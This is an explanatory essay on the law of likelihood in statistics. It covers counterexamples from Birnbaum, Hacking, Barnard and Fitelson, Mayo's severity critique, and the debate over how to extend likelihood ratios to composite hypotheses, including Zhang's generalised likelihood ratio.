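Birnbaum had published a version without infinite densities in 1969, and he later cited it to explain why he had changed his mind about likelihood. In his example, an instrument measures an unknown whole number μ between minus ten billion and ten billion. The instrument is either perfect, in which case it always reads μ, or imprecise. An imprecise instrument reads μ 1% of the time, and the probability of other readings falls with their distance from μ, reaching zero at a distance of 100.

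If the instrument reads 17, the hypothesis that it is perfect and μ is 17 gives this reading a probability of 1. The hypothesis that it is imprecise and μ is 17 gives the reading a probability of 0.01, and the probability is lower still if it is imprecise and μ has any other value. So the law favours the first hypothesis by at least 100 to 1 over every hypothesis on which the instrument is imprecise. The same would happen with any other reading, so if the instrument is imprecise, the law is certain to favour a false hypothesis strongly.

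Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’ or ‘determinist’ hypothesis*, replies that Birnbaum replaced one question with another. We want to know whether the instrument is perfect, and μ is a nuisance parameter, but the ratio of 100 compares two hypotheses that both fix μ at 17. If we already knew that μ was 17, a reading of 17 would be good evidence that the instrument was perfect.

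Lew compares this to an urn that contains either 10,000 balls of one colour, or 100 balls of that colour and 9,900 balls in 200 other colours. If we know that colour is red, drawing a red ball favours the single-colour urn by 100 to 1. If we don't know the colour, drawing one ball doesn't help us tell which urn we have, because any urn would produce a ball of some colour.

Lew removes μ from Birnbaum's problem by counting the distinct values among the readings. One reading always gives one distinct value, so the likelihood ratio between a perfect and an imprecise instrument is 1. He notes that averaging the likelihood over all values of μ gives the same answer. Suppose we start with even odds that the instrument is perfect and treat every μ as equally probable. After a reading of 17, the probability is 50% for "perfect and 17" and 0.5% for "imprecise and 17", which is the ratio of 100. The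 other 49.5% is spread over the 198 other values of μ that an imprecise instrument could have misread as 17, so the odds that the instrument is perfect are still even.

A second reading would provide real evidence. If it differs from the first, the instrument can't be perfect, and if it agrees, the evidence favours a perfect instrument, because an imprecise one rarely gives the same reading twice. Lew puts the probability of an imprecise instrument doing so at less than one in 10,000, but that is the probability that both readings equal one particular value. The probability that they agree on any value is about one in 150. His conclusion still holds, but the likelihood ratio for a perfect instrument over an imprecise one is about 150 rather than 10,000.

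Birnbaum's example therefore doesn't refute the law for simple hypotheses, since the ratio of 100 is right for the pair it compares. But Lew needs more than the law to reach a sensible answer about the instrument. "The instrument is perfect" covers billions of simple hypotheses, one for each μ, so he has to either discard part of the data or average over the hypotheses.

Hacking also gave an example to support his doubt that equal likelihood ratios always mean equal evidence. Suppose we capture an enemy tank with the serial number 2,176 and know that the numbers start at 1. If the enemy made N tanks, each serial number has a probability of 1/N, so the best-supported total is 2,176, the smallest one possible. Hacking could tolerate that as a comparison between single totals. The likelihood ratio for 2,176 over 3,000 is 3,000/2,176, or 1.38. But he could not believe that this is exactly as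 much support as a ratio of 1.38 between two possible means of a normally distributed measurement.

A frequentist can support his hunch with error rates. If the enemy really made 3,000 tanks, there is a 73% chance that a captured tank will favour 2,176 over 3,000 by a factor of 1.38. For two means of a normal distribution, chosen in advance, the chance of a ratio at least that large in favour of the false one is at most about 21%. However, both ratios multiply the odds by 1.38, which is what Royall meant by equal strength. Hacking's example shows that equal ratios can come with very different error rates, but it is a counterexample only for someone who already thinks that strength of evidence depends on error rates.

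### Hypotheses chosen after the data

Barnard showed how to construct such examples in any problem. Whatever hypothesis we start with, there is a better-supported rival, "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". In the drug trial, this would be the hypothesis that each of the nine patients who improved was certain to improve and each of the other eight was certain not to. It gives the data a probability of 1, compared with about one in 127,000 under the best-fitting constant success rate, 9/17.

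Lew objects that the law only compares parameter values within one statistical model, and the usual model gives every patient the same chance of success. When he made this point in the comments on Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), another commenter asked why we can't enlarge the model to include both hypotheses. Lew answered that a model that included the sure-thing hypothesis would leave nothing to compare. This seems wrong, because both hypotheses give a definite probability to the same 17 outcomes, and Royall's statement of the law requires nothing else.

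Likelihoodists do better to accept the ratio and give the same answer Royall gave about the cards. There are 131,072 hypotheses of this kind, one for each possible sequence of results. If we consider them equally probable, together they give every sequence a probability of one in 131,072, just as a constant success rate of 0.5 does. The trial therefore doesn't change the odds between "every patient's result was predetermined" and "the success rate is 0.5".

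Mayo thinks this kind of answer misses the point. On her view, data are good evidence for a claim only if the method had a good chance of exposing any flaws in the claim, a requirement she calls severity. The law lets a researcher look at the data first and then search for a rival that fits, like the Texan who shoots at a barn and paints a target around the bullet holes. Mayo recalls that when she raised this with Royall over lunch around 1998, he said he was doing statistics and didn't know about these philosophical issues.

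The order matters because the 1/k bound on misleading evidence covers only a single rival chosen in advance. With m rivals chosen in advance, the probability that at least one beats the truth by a factor of k can be as high as m/k. For the 52 trick decks and a ratio of 52, the probability reaches that maximum of 52/52, so when the deck is normal, some trick deck is certain to beat it by that factor.

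At a 1959 forum, the statistician Leonard Savage defended the likelihood principle. Peter Armitage, an expert on medical trials, asked him about researchers who keep sampling until the data are far enough from their hypothesis. Savage answered with the bound for two hypotheses fixed in advance. Mayo calls this a sleight of hand, because Armitage's researchers had not fixed a rival hypothesis in advance.

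She is right that the difference is large. With normal measurements whose true mean is zero, a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of a false mean is unlikely if the researcher chose that mean in advance. But a researcher who keeps sampling is certain to find the average 2.04 standard errors from zero eventually, and the likelihood ratio then favours that average over zero as the true mean by 8 to 1. Mayo gives a 53% probability that the average reaches 1.96 standard errors from zero within 1,000 measurements. At that distance, the ratio for the best-fitting mean is 6.8.

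With a fixed sample size, the damage depends on how freely the researcher can search. Suppose that the true success rate in the 17-patient trial is 0.5:

| Rival hypothesis | Probability of a ratio of 8 or more over the truth |
|---|---|
| A success rate of 0.2, chosen in advance | 2.5% |
| Whichever success rate fits best | 4.9% |
| A success rate of 0.8, on whichever of 20 independent outcomes fits it best | 39% |
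| A predetermined result for each patient, matched to the data | 100% |

Picking the best-fitting rate after the trial does little harm here, because a single number can't be adjusted to fit every chance pattern in the data. Searching through 20 outcomes, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure, is much worse, and it is a realistic worry. Mayo cites the physician Ben Goldacre, who is dismayed that medical journals keep publishing trials whose authors changed the outcomes after seeing the data, and that some journals defend this.

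Royall's answer was again that a suspicious hypothesis should start with a low prior probability. Mayo makes three objections. The same hypothesis can be plausible whether a researcher chose it in advance or found it by searching the data, so its prior probability can't explain why it deserves less credit in the second case. People also find explanations invented after the fact, including their own, very convincing. And the method relies on the researcher's judgement to catch bad inferences, when the researcher is the person most likely to be biased.

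The second and third complaints are good reasons not to rely on likelihood ratios alone in practice. The first is less convincing. Suppose two people see the same ace of diamonds. One had guessed beforehand that the deck was all aces of diamonds, and the other thought of it only after seeing the card. If the guess was random, it is hard to see why the first person should be more confident that the hypothesis is true. If the first person had a reason for the guess, such as having seen someone swap the cards, that reason is extra information and belongs in the prior odds.

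The timing matters much more when readers see only the most favorable result. If a report gives a ratio of 11 for one outcome and omits the other 19, readers can't tell whether the drug did nothing for those 19, which would be a reason to doubt that it worked on the twentieth. The missing results are data, so a likelihoodist has as much reason as anyone to want them, but readers can't tell from the ratio that they are missing. Mayo points out that the CONSORT guidelines for reporting medical trials treat selective reporting of outcomes as misleading, whereas the law of likelihood has no rule about it.

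### The ace of spades and the black card

The philosopher Branden Fitelson attacked even the first part of the law, about which hypothesis the data favour. In his example, someone draws a card from a well-shuffled deck and tells us only that it is a spade. The two hypotheses are that the card is the ace of spades and that it is black. The ace of spades is certain to be a spade, while a black card is a spade only half the time, so under the law the evidence favours "ace of spades" over "black" by 2 to 1. Yet a spade is certain to be black and has only a 1 in 13 chance of being the ace.

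Appealing to a low prior probability doesn't answer this counterexample, because the objection is about the evidence itself. The evidence raised the probability of "black" from 50% to 100%, and no evidence can support a hypothesis more strongly than by proving it. A review of Elliott Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution* cites Fitelson's result against Sober's view that the law holds for Bayesians as well as likelihoodists.

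The two hypotheses are odd rivals, though, because the ace of spades is a black card. A likelihoodist can restrict the law to hypotheses that can't both be true, and compare "ace of spades" with "some other black card". Of the 25 other black cards, 12 are spades, so the ratio is 25/12, or about 2.1, in favour of the ace. This is reasonable, because learning that the card is a spade eliminates 13 of the 25 other black cards and moves the odds on the ace from 1:25 to 1:12. The evidence also no longer proves the less favoured hypothesis, because the card might be the ace.

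The restriction excludes none of the statistical problems that the law was designed for, because two different success rates can't both be the true one, and neither can two distinct distributions in a model. Fitelson's case still matters to anyone who wants a law that covers all pairs of hypotheses, including those where one entails the other.

A Bayesian who measures support by the change in probability would still say that the news of a spade favours "some other black card", whose probability rose by 44 percentage points, over the ace, whose probability rose by 6. But that comparison depends heavily on there being 25 other black cards, whereas the likelihood ratio depends only on how probable a spade is under each hypothesis. In *Contrastive Confirmation*, Chandler (2013) compares four probabilistic accounts of when evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and concludes that the law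 of likelihood is better than the alternatives.

### Evidence without guidance

Gandenberger has defended the likelihood principle with a new proof and offered new responses to four purported counterexamples to the principle and the law. He still rejects likelihoodism, though not because he thinks the law is false. *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (Gandenberger 2014) argues that a complete method for science should tell us which hypotheses to commit ourselves to, and offers a proof that no rule based on likelihoods alone can meet even minimal requirements for doing so.

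Suppose our rule is to prefer any hypothesis that beats its rival by at least 32 to 1. Then after drawing any card from any deck, we would prefer some trick deck to a normal one. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. In the drug trial, the hypothesis that the results were predetermined beats a success rate of 0.5 by a factor that doubles with each new patient, so it would eventually pass any threshold.

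The obvious reply is that the law was never meant to guide belief or action. Royall separated the question of how to interpret evidence from the questions of what to believe and what to do, so the law isn't defective for leaving the last two unanswered. Likelihood ratios can still help people answer them if they supply prior odds and, for decisions, utilities. Readers who disagree about the prior odds can all use the same published ratio.

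But those readers need prior odds. *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* describes avoiding the standard objections to frequentism as one of the approach's main attractions, and many people came to it hoping to avoid them without using priors. If they need priors whenever they decide what to believe or do, they are using likelihoods as a Bayesian would. A likelihoodist can accept this and treat the law as one part of scientific reasoning, but that won't satisfy someone who wanted it to replace both Bayesian and frequentist methods.

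Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, thinks this concedes too much. He argues that Gandenberger's proof fails, and that a broadly likelihoodist approach can guide beliefs about how credible one hypothesis is relative to another, even without well-grounded prior probabilities. Anyone who defends such a rule has to explain why we shouldn't find the trick deck more credible than the normal one, and the ratio of 52 doesn't explain this by itself.

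Mayo and Gandenberger discussed the problem under her 2014 post. She thinks rivals built to fit the data make the law "bankrupt" as an account of evidence, while he thinks they show why evidence and warranted belief need separate accounts. He wrote that if someone developed a theory of warranted belief that violated the likelihood principle, his only objection to calling it a theory of evidence would be about terminology. Mayo replied that she wanted to measure how well a test had probed a claim, not to say what to believe. She said she could know that a claim was true and still reject a particular test as "horrible evidence" for it.

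## Why does the law give no verdict on composite hypotheses?

The arguments so far have been about pairs of simple hypotheses. A composite hypothesis, such as "the drug works", doesn't give the data the definite probability that the law needs. An urn example of Royall's shows why common sense can't get around this problem.

An urn contains white and red balls, and we know that the share of white balls is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. We draw five balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and none is white. The probability of this result is 243/1,024 if the share is 1/4, 32/1,024 if it is 1/2, and 1/1,024 if it is 3/4. So the draws favour 1/4 over 1/2 by a ratio of about 7.6, and 1/2 over 3/4 by a ratio of 32.

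The same draws can be used to argue both for and against the hypothesis that the urn is unevenly mixed. "Even" means a share of 1/2, while "uneven" is the composite "1/4 or 3/4". One could argue that the draws support "uneven" because a share of 1/4 explains them best, or that they count against it because they nearly rule out a share of 3/4.

Suppose the urn came from a stockroom with 100 even urns and 100 uneven ones. Of the uneven urns, 50 have a white share of 1/4 and 50 have a share of 3/4. If we drew five balls from every urn, we would expect no white ball from about 11.9 of the uneven urns and 3.1 of the even ones. The result raises the probability that our urn is uneven from 50% to 79%. Now suppose that only 10 of the uneven urns have a share of 1/4 and the other 90 have a share of 3/4. We would then expect no white ball from about 2.5 of the uneven urns and still 3.1 of the even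 ones. The same result now lowers the probability that our urn is uneven from 50% to 44%.

### The weights inside a hypothesis

The general formula takes two lines of algebra. Let the composite hypothesis consist of A₁ and A₂, let B be its simple rival, and write p₁, p₂ and p_B for the probabilities they give the data. Before the data, the odds on the composite against B are

[P(A₁) + P(A₂)] / P(B).

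After the data, Bayes's theorem makes them

[P(A₁)p₁ + P(A₂)p₂] / [P(B)p_B].

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the factor by which the data change the odds:

w × p₁/p_B + (1 − w) × p₂/p_B, where w = P(A₁)/[P(A₁) + P(A₂)].

This is a weighted average of the two ordinary likelihood ratios. The prior probability of B and the total prior probability of the composite have cancelled, just as priors cancel in the simple case, where people with different priors can share one likelihood ratio. The average still depends on w, the fraction of the composite's prior probability that belongs to A₁, and two people who agree on how probable the composite is can disagree about w.

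For the urn, the factor in favour of "uneven" is 7.59w + 0.03(1 − w), where w is the weight on a share of 1/4:

| Weight on 1/4 | Weight on 3/4 | Factor for "uneven" over "even" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.128 | 0.872 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

The draws favor neither "even" nor "uneven" when the prior probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 are in the ratio 31 to 211. For anyone who gives 1/4 relatively more weight than that, the draws support "uneven", and for anyone who gives it less, they support "even". The five draws can't show which weights are right, because the weights describe what was probable before anyone drew a ball.

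Bayesians supply the weights and call the result a Bayes factor. According to Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, the wish to avoid choosing such weights was the main reason for limiting the law to simple hypotheses.

Giving every member of the hypothesis the same weight is arbitrary when the parameter is continuous, even if it seems harmless for two urns, because the result depends on how we express the parameter. If we treat all success rates θ between 0 and 1 as equally probable, there is a 50% chance that θ is below 0.5. But we could also describe the drug by θ², the chance that two patients both improve. If we treat all values of θ² as equally probable, the chance that θ is below 0.5 is only 25%. In *Inverse Probability*, Fisher (1930) made this objection to assuming a flat prior out of ignorance, which he thought was as arbitrary as any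 other choice.

The same article contains his best-known remark about composite hypotheses. If A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. But the likelihood of "A or B", he wrote, means no more than "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which nobody can state without knowing which man is meant. He was warning readers who kept treating likelihood as a kind of probability. By the same reasoning, he said we can state the relative likelihood that a correlation is exactly 0.6, but not the probability that it lies between 0.595 and 0.605.

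Adding the likelihoods would be a mistake. For the urn, the sum for "uneven" is 244/1,024, which would favor "uneven" over "even" by 7.6 to 1 whatever the stockroom contained. Splitting a hypothesis into finer versions would also raise its total without any new evidence.

In his 1935 paper, Fisher noted that Neyman and Pearson had tried to extend the definition of likelihood to classes of hypotheses, and he set their extension aside in one sentence.

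People who want to extend the law to composite hypotheses accept that something is lost. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023) applies an extended version to trials that search for the right dose of a cancer drug, where the hypotheses are composite, but concedes that no likelihood ratio for such hypotheses can keep its fixed meaning as the change in the odds. Chugg and colleagues similarly write that extensions to composite hypotheses often lose the "comfortable logic" by which a ratio of 8 means that one hypothesis made the data eight times as probable.

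### When the weights make no difference

In some cases the weights don't matter, so the law can cover composite hypotheses without any new principle. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, finds two such cases in earlier work by Royall and others.

In one case, the data are equally probable under every member of the composite. Suppose we draw a white ball and then a red one from the urn. The probability of this result is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 if the share of white balls is 1/4, and 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 if it is 3/4. "Uneven" therefore gives the result a probability of 3/16 however we divide the weight between the two shares. "Even" gives it 1/4, so the draws favour "even" by a ratio of 4/3. For this result, though not in general, "uneven" behaves like a simple hypothesis.

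In this case, after one white and one red ball, the likelihood ratio between "the share is 1/4" and "the share is 1/4 or 3/4" is 1, so the draws support the two hypotheses equally well. Yet the second is true whenever the first is, so it can't be less probable. It had this advantage before any balls were drawn, and Royall's answer was that the advantage comes from logic, not from the draws.

In the other case, every member of one hypothesis gives the data a higher probability than every member of its rival. Suppose five draws produce no white ball, and the hypotheses are "the share of white balls is 1/4 or 1/2" and "the share is 3/4". The likelihood ratios of 1/4 and 1/2 against 3/4 are 243 and 32. Any weighted average of them lies between those two values, so the draws favour the first hypothesis whatever the weights are.

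But only the direction of the evidence is certain. The factor could be 33 or 240, and Zhang remarks that earlier writers said little about how to measure the strength of the evidence in this situation. One could report that the factor is at least 32, which is often all a reader needs.

When both hypotheses are composite, each has its own set of weights, and the factor is one weighted average of likelihoods divided by another. It can range from the lowest likelihood in the first hypothesis divided by the highest in the second, to the highest in the first divided by the lowest in the second. If the two ranges of likelihoods overlap, some weights make the factor larger than 1 and others make it smaller, so whether the odds rise or fall depends on the prior. Royall gave this as his reason for not extending the law to composite hypotheses.

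### Nine successes in 17 patients

Royall used the trial with nine successes in 17 patients to show that the overlap also occurs in an ordinary medical question. The old treatment had a success rate of about 0.2. The researchers hoped the new one would reach perhaps 0.8 or more, and the natural question was whether it beat the old one at all. Answering that means comparing θ ≤ 0.2 with θ > 0.2, which are both composite hypotheses.

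A conventional test can handle this by calculating the probability that a treatment no better than the old one would produce nine or more successes. That probability is about 0.26% if θ is exactly 0.2, and lower for any smaller θ. So the researchers can reject θ ≤ 0.2 at any significance level above about 0.003, and most people would read this as very strong evidence that the new treatment is better.

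The law doesn't permit that conclusion, because the likelihoods overlap:

| Comparison | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 over 0.2 | 89 |
| 0.8 over 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.2 over 0.9 | 22 |

The last row causes the trouble because a success rate of 0.9 is included in "θ > 0.2" but makes nine successes in 17 much less probable than a rate of 0.2 does. With a rate of 0.9, one would expect about 15 successes.

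The overlap comes only from success rates above about 0.84, which have a lower likelihood than 0.2. If the researchers had been sure from the start that no treatment for this condition works more than 84% of the time, every remaining value above 0.2 would have a higher likelihood than every value up to 0.2, and the law would favour "better than the old treatment" without any weights.

Even with the high rates included, only an extreme prior reverses the direction of the evidence. Suppose someone thinks that, if the new treatment is better, its success rate is either 0.5 or 0.9. The factor in favour of "0.5 or 0.9" over 0.2 is 89w + 0.045(1 − w), where w is the weight on 0.5, which exceeds 1 when w is above about 1.1%. So the trial counts against "better" only for someone who was already about 99% sure that a better treatment would have a success rate of 0.9, and hardly any medical researcher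 would start with that belief.

The strength of the evidence, however, varies enormously across reasonable weights. If "better" means a success rate of 0.8 and "no better" means 0.2, the factor is 4. If "better" means 0.5 and "no better" means 0.1, the factor is about 17,700. Both pairs are reasonable choices. Royall was therefore right that the law supplies no single number for this comparison. The trial still does not leave the question open, because almost any reasonable weights favor the same hypothesis.

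### Royall and Blume's advice

Royall advised giving up on the composite comparison and reporting several simple ones. The trial is strong evidence for 0.5 over any rate up to 0.2, with a likelihood ratio of at least 89. It is also fairly strong evidence for 0.5 over 0.8, the rate researchers had hoped for, and over any higher rate, with a ratio of at least 22. The evidence for 0.8 over 0.2 is weak.

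The biostatistician Jeffrey Blume took the same position in a 2002 tutorial. He argued that researchers should show a graph of the likelihood function, and that "no further reduction or summarization of the evidence is necessary", as Zhang quotes him. He returned to the subject in *Likelihood and Composite Hypotheses* (2013), a comment on a proposal for clinical trials. According to Bickel, Blume saw no need there to give a composite hypothesis a strength of evidence. A likelihood interval already shows which values the data support better than others.

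*Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* explains that a graph of the likelihood function shows the evidence over the entire parameter space, so readers can make whichever comparison matters to them. In our trial, the graph shows that every value up to 0.2 lies outside the k = 32 interval. Most readers would accept that as an answer to whether the treatment is better, even though it isn't officially a comparison between the two composite hypotheses.

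Blume also worried that there is no reason to prefer one way of combining many likelihoods into one number. We could take the highest likelihood in each hypothesis, the lowest, or a weighted average. In the urn example, the highest gives a likelihood ratio of 7.6 for "uneven" over "even", the lowest gives 1/32, and an average with equal weights gives 3.8.

Zhang replies that many statistical problems have more than one solution, and that taking the lowest likelihood makes no sense. In the drug trial, a success rate of 0 makes nine successes impossible, so the lowest likelihood in "θ is between 0 and 1" is zero. Under that rule, the trial would be infinitely strong evidence for θ = 0.2 over a hypothesis that has to be true. Blume's worry still applies, because ruling out the lowest likelihood leaves the highest likelihood and every possible weighted average as options.

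### The one-sided test

Mayo thinks likelihoodists present a limitation of their method as a strength. Comparisons such as θ ≤ 0.2 against θ > 0.2 are among the most common in statistics, and frequentists have a test for them that detects every value in the alternative at least as well as any other test with the same error rate. In *How likelihoodists exaggerate evidence from statistical tests*, Mayo (2014) complains that Royall found his own method could not handle the problem and concluded that the tests were at fault.

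She also objects to his reason. Royall refused to call the trial strong evidence for θ > 0.2 because 0.2 beats 0.9. Mayo takes him to mean that rejecting θ ≤ 0.2 would amount to saying that every value above 0.2 is better supported than every value up to 0.2, a meaning she calls "highly idiosyncratic". People who use significance tests mean only that the rate exceeds 0.2 by some amount. They can then ask by how much. On her figures, the trial is strong evidence that the rate is above 0.3, with a severity of about 0.97, and decent evidence that it is above 0.4, with a severity of about 0.84. (Exact binomial calculations give slightly lower values, 0.96 and 0.80.)

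She is right about what the test means, but Royall had a reason for his condition on "better than 0.2". He wanted a measure of evidence that doesn't depend on the weights, and his condition is the one under which the data move the odds in the same direction whatever the weights are.

The test avoids the weights in another way. It uses the value in θ ≤ 0.2 that makes nine or more successes most probable, which is 0.2 itself, so the error rate is guaranteed to be no higher for any other value in the hypothesis. The p-value calculation never uses the probability of the data under θ > 0.2. This makes the calculation possible, but it also means that the p-value can't measure how much better one hypothesis explains the data than the other. If the only alternative to θ ≤ 0.2 were a rate of 0.9 or more, nine successes would still have a p-value of 0.003, although the data would be at least 22 times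 as probable under 0.2 as under any value in the alternative. This problem doesn't arise for the actual question because, as Mayo stresses, her alternative includes the values in between, and rates around 0.5 fit the data very well.

*Statistical significance and its critics* makes the same complaint with a vaccine example. Researchers want to know whether the efficacy is above 30% or at most 30%, but a strict likelihoodist can't compare the two because some values above 30% fit the data worse than 30% does. On this view, comparing single values is the wrong goal anyway, because one value can fit the data better than another even when both are unlikely. Mayo's example, from the drug trial, is the likelihood ratio of 4 for 0.8 over 0.2.

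The whole likelihood function shows when this has happened, and Lew defended the law along these lines in the comments on Mayo's post. When she asked what happens to all the points in between, he answered that they are on the graph, "available for your consideration by simple inspection". This answers the charge that single comparisons mislead, at least if researchers publish the graph, but not her main charge, that the graph doesn't answer someone who asks whether the treatment is better.

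Mayo's other example is less fair to Royall. He wrote that the trial is rather strong evidence for success rates of about 0.5 over 0.2. She objects that the data barely support a rate above 0.5, a claim with a confidence level of only about 50%. But Royall never endorsed that composite hypothesis, and the rival he named was 0.2. Another commenter pointed out that likelihoodists call the observed rate the best-supported value, which is not the same as inferring that it is the true one.

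### Questions that need an answer

Zhang's dissatisfaction is harder to dismiss as partisan because he shares Royall's view of evidence and was working at the US Food and Drug Administration when he wrote his article. He objects that the choice of values for pairwise comparisons is subjective. A company could report the ratio of 89 for 0.5 over 0.2, while a critic could report the ratio of 4 for 0.8 over 0.2. Even a long list of such comparisons may leave it unclear whether the data support "better" or "no better", and by how much.

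Regulators can't always leave questions about composite hypotheses unanswered, because the purpose of a trial determines which hypotheses it tests. A company testing a new drug usually has to show that it is better than a placebo, or that it is not worse than the standard treatment by more than a stated margin. Zhang describes a trial in which 164 children with a kidney cancer received either chemotherapy or radiation. The goal was to show that the response rate for chemotherapy was no more than 10 percentage points below the rate for radiation. That hypothesis covers a region of possible pairs of rates, and no single pair can represent it. A company making a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the brand-name product. By the usual standard, the ratio of their average absorption levels has to be between 0.8 and 1.25, which is also a composite hypothesis.

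These examples also show a practical limit to Blume's advice. With one success rate, the likelihood function is a curve that anyone can inspect, and with two it is a surface. Zhang's model for a trial of a generic drug has five unknown parameters (two averages, two standard deviations and a correlation), and nobody can draw the likelihood function for all five. Researchers have to reduce it to fewer parameters before they can graph it, so publishing a graph doesn't spare them from choosing a method of reduction.

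Researchers who adopt the likelihood approach may still want a single number to summarize the evidence. *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*, the protocol for a placebo-controlled trial of plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients, uses the approach because the investigators expected the trial's monitoring board to make unplanned checks of the data during the pandemic. It bases decisions on an estimate of the treatment effect, an interval around it and a single-number summary of the relative evidence. Under the original law, such a number exists only if the investigators first pick two exact treatment effects to compare. A monitoring board that wants to know whether the plasma helps at all needs a further rule, and Zhang proposes representing each composite hypothesis by its best-supported member.

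## Can a composite hypothesis be judged by its best-supported member?

Under Zhang's rule, the best-supported member of each composite hypothesis represents the whole hypothesis. In the trial with nine successes in 17 patients, the best-supported success rate above 0.2 is 9/17, and the best-supported rate up to 0.2 is 0.2 itself. The likelihood ratio of the first to the second is 91, so under the rule the trial is strong evidence that the new treatment beats the old one.

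Statisticians call this rule the general law of likelihood. Like the original law, it has a part about direction and a part about strength:

- The data support A over B if the highest likelihood in A is greater than the highest likelihood in B.
- The highest likelihood in A divided by the highest in B, called the generalised likelihood ratio, measures the strength of that support.

Some hypotheses have no member with the highest likelihood. If only two of the 17 patients had improved, the likelihood would keep rising as the rate fell towards 0.2, but the hypothesis that the rate is above 0.2 excludes 0.2 itself. The general law then uses the limit, which here is the likelihood of 0.2. When both hypotheses are simple, each has only one member, so the general law gives the same answer as the original law.

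### Two axioms and a theorem

Zhang derives the first part of the general law from two axioms:

1. If even the lowest likelihood in A is greater than the highest likelihood in B, the data support A over B.
2. If the data support a hypothesis over B, they also support over B anything that this hypothesis entails.

To prove this, suppose that the highest likelihood in A is greater than the highest in B. Then A has a member, a, whose likelihood is greater than that of every member of B. By the first axiom, the data support the simple hypothesis a over B. Because a entails A, the second axiom implies that the data support A over B.

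In the drug trial, the first step is that the data support "the rate is 9/17" over "the rate is at most 0.2", because the likelihood of 9/17 is at least 91 times that of any rate up to 0.2. The second step is that the data therefore support "the rate is above 0.2", which must be true if the rate is 9/17.

Few people would object to the first step. Royall had already accepted that the evidence clearly favors one of two hypotheses when their ranges of likelihoods don't overlap. He, Huang and Liang, who published axioms for the problem in 2007, had accepted this too. Their axioms covered only models with finitely many parameter values, and Zhang writes that they didn't suggest a practical solution. Chalom and Prado (2015), in *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm*, see no reason to reject the first axiom except a prior decision to ignore composite hypotheses.

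Zhang goes beyond Royall with his second axiom. Under it, the poor fit of a 90% success rate no longer counts against "better than the old treatment". He must also say that five draws without a white ball support "uneven" over "even", even when the urn comes from the stockroom where that result makes "uneven" less probable. He argues that we should interpret evidence in a logically consistent way. It would be odd to tell a doctor that the trial supports a rate of 9/17 over "no better than the old treatment" but doesn't support "better".

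Readers who distrust the second axiom can stop after the first step. Chalom and Prado do roughly this for ecological models. They compare the single best-supported set of birth and survival rates with every set that implies a decline, rather than asking whether the data support "the population is growing" over "the population is declining". For the drug trial, the corresponding report would be that the data favor a rate of 9/17 over every rate up to 0.2 by at least 91 to 1. This claim is weaker than one about the composite hypotheses, although the number is the same.

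Zhang's theorem covers only which hypothesis the evidence favours. He says that using the generalised likelihood ratio to measure the strength of the evidence "does not follow from the axioms", although it seems natural to him. The square root of the ratio would satisfy both axioms equally well, and it would turn the 91 into 9.6. The original law rules out the square root for simple hypotheses, but neither axiom requires composite hypotheses to use the same scale.

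### Coherence

A stronger requirement, coherence, narrows the choice of measure. A measure of support is coherent if a hypothesis never receives less support than another hypothesis that entails it. The generalised likelihood ratio is coherent because adding members to a hypothesis can't lower its highest likelihood. Making a hypothesis vaguer in this way raises the ratio only if one of the new members fits the data better than all the old ones.

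If a measure is coherent and agrees with the original law about simple hypotheses, it must give "the rate is above 0.2" a support of at least 91 over "the rate is exactly 0.2", because that is the support it gives to a rate of 9/17. So when the rival is simple, the generalised likelihood ratio is the smallest value that such a measure can take. Coherence also allows larger values. Adding up the likelihoods, for example, is coherent, though its faults make it useless as a measure of evidence.

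In a 2008 preprint, Bickel pointed out that Bayes factors and p-values are not coherent. The urn shows this for Bayes factors, because after the five draws without a white ball, the factor over an even urn was 7.6 for a white share of 1/4 but only 3.8 for "1/4 or 3/4" with equal weights. A Bayesian can reply that the factor measures how much the draws changed the odds, not how probable the hypothesis is now. After the draws, "1/4 or 3/4" is always at least as probable as "1/4".

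In the drug trial, the usual one-sided test of "the success rate is at most 0.3" gives a p-value of 0.04. A two-sided test of "the success rate is exactly 0.3" gives 0.06 or 0.08, depending on how one counts results in the other direction. At the 5% level, a researcher would reject "at most 0.3" but not "exactly 0.3", although "exactly 0.3" implies "at most 0.3". Patriota (2015), in *A measure of evidence based on the likelihood-ratio statistics*, explains that such conflicts arise because p-values measure each null hypothesis on its own scale. The generalised likelihood ratio uses the same scale for both. The best-supported member of each hypothesis is 0.3, so the likelihood ratio favouring 9/17 is 6.9 to 1 in both cases.

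### The best explanation

In *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, Bickel (2012) derives the same measure independently of Zhang. The derivation combines the original law with a statistical version of inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. On this approach, a composite hypothesis explains the data as well as its best member does. Similarly, a detective who wonders whether a burglar had inside help would compare the most convincing story with an accomplice to the most convincing story without one, however many far-fetched stories there were on either side.

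*The sufficiency of the evidence, the relevancy of the evidence* (Bickel, 2021) gives an example from cosmology with invented numbers. Some astronomical data have a probability of 1/8 under the big bang theory, 1/128 under the steady state theory and under a range of theories between the two, and zero under any other theory. The generalised likelihood ratio for the big bang over "some other theory" is therefore 16. Inventing more theories that make the data impossible would leave the ratio at 16. The average probability of the data across the rival theories, however, could fall with each such addition, depending on how much weight the new theory received.

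The example also shows that a simple hypothesis can be better supported than its own negation when no rival has a likelihood close to its own, as with the big bang theory. In a smooth model like that of the drug trial, nearby values always have almost the same likelihood, so even the best-supported rate, 9/17, has a likelihood ratio of only 1 over "some other rate".

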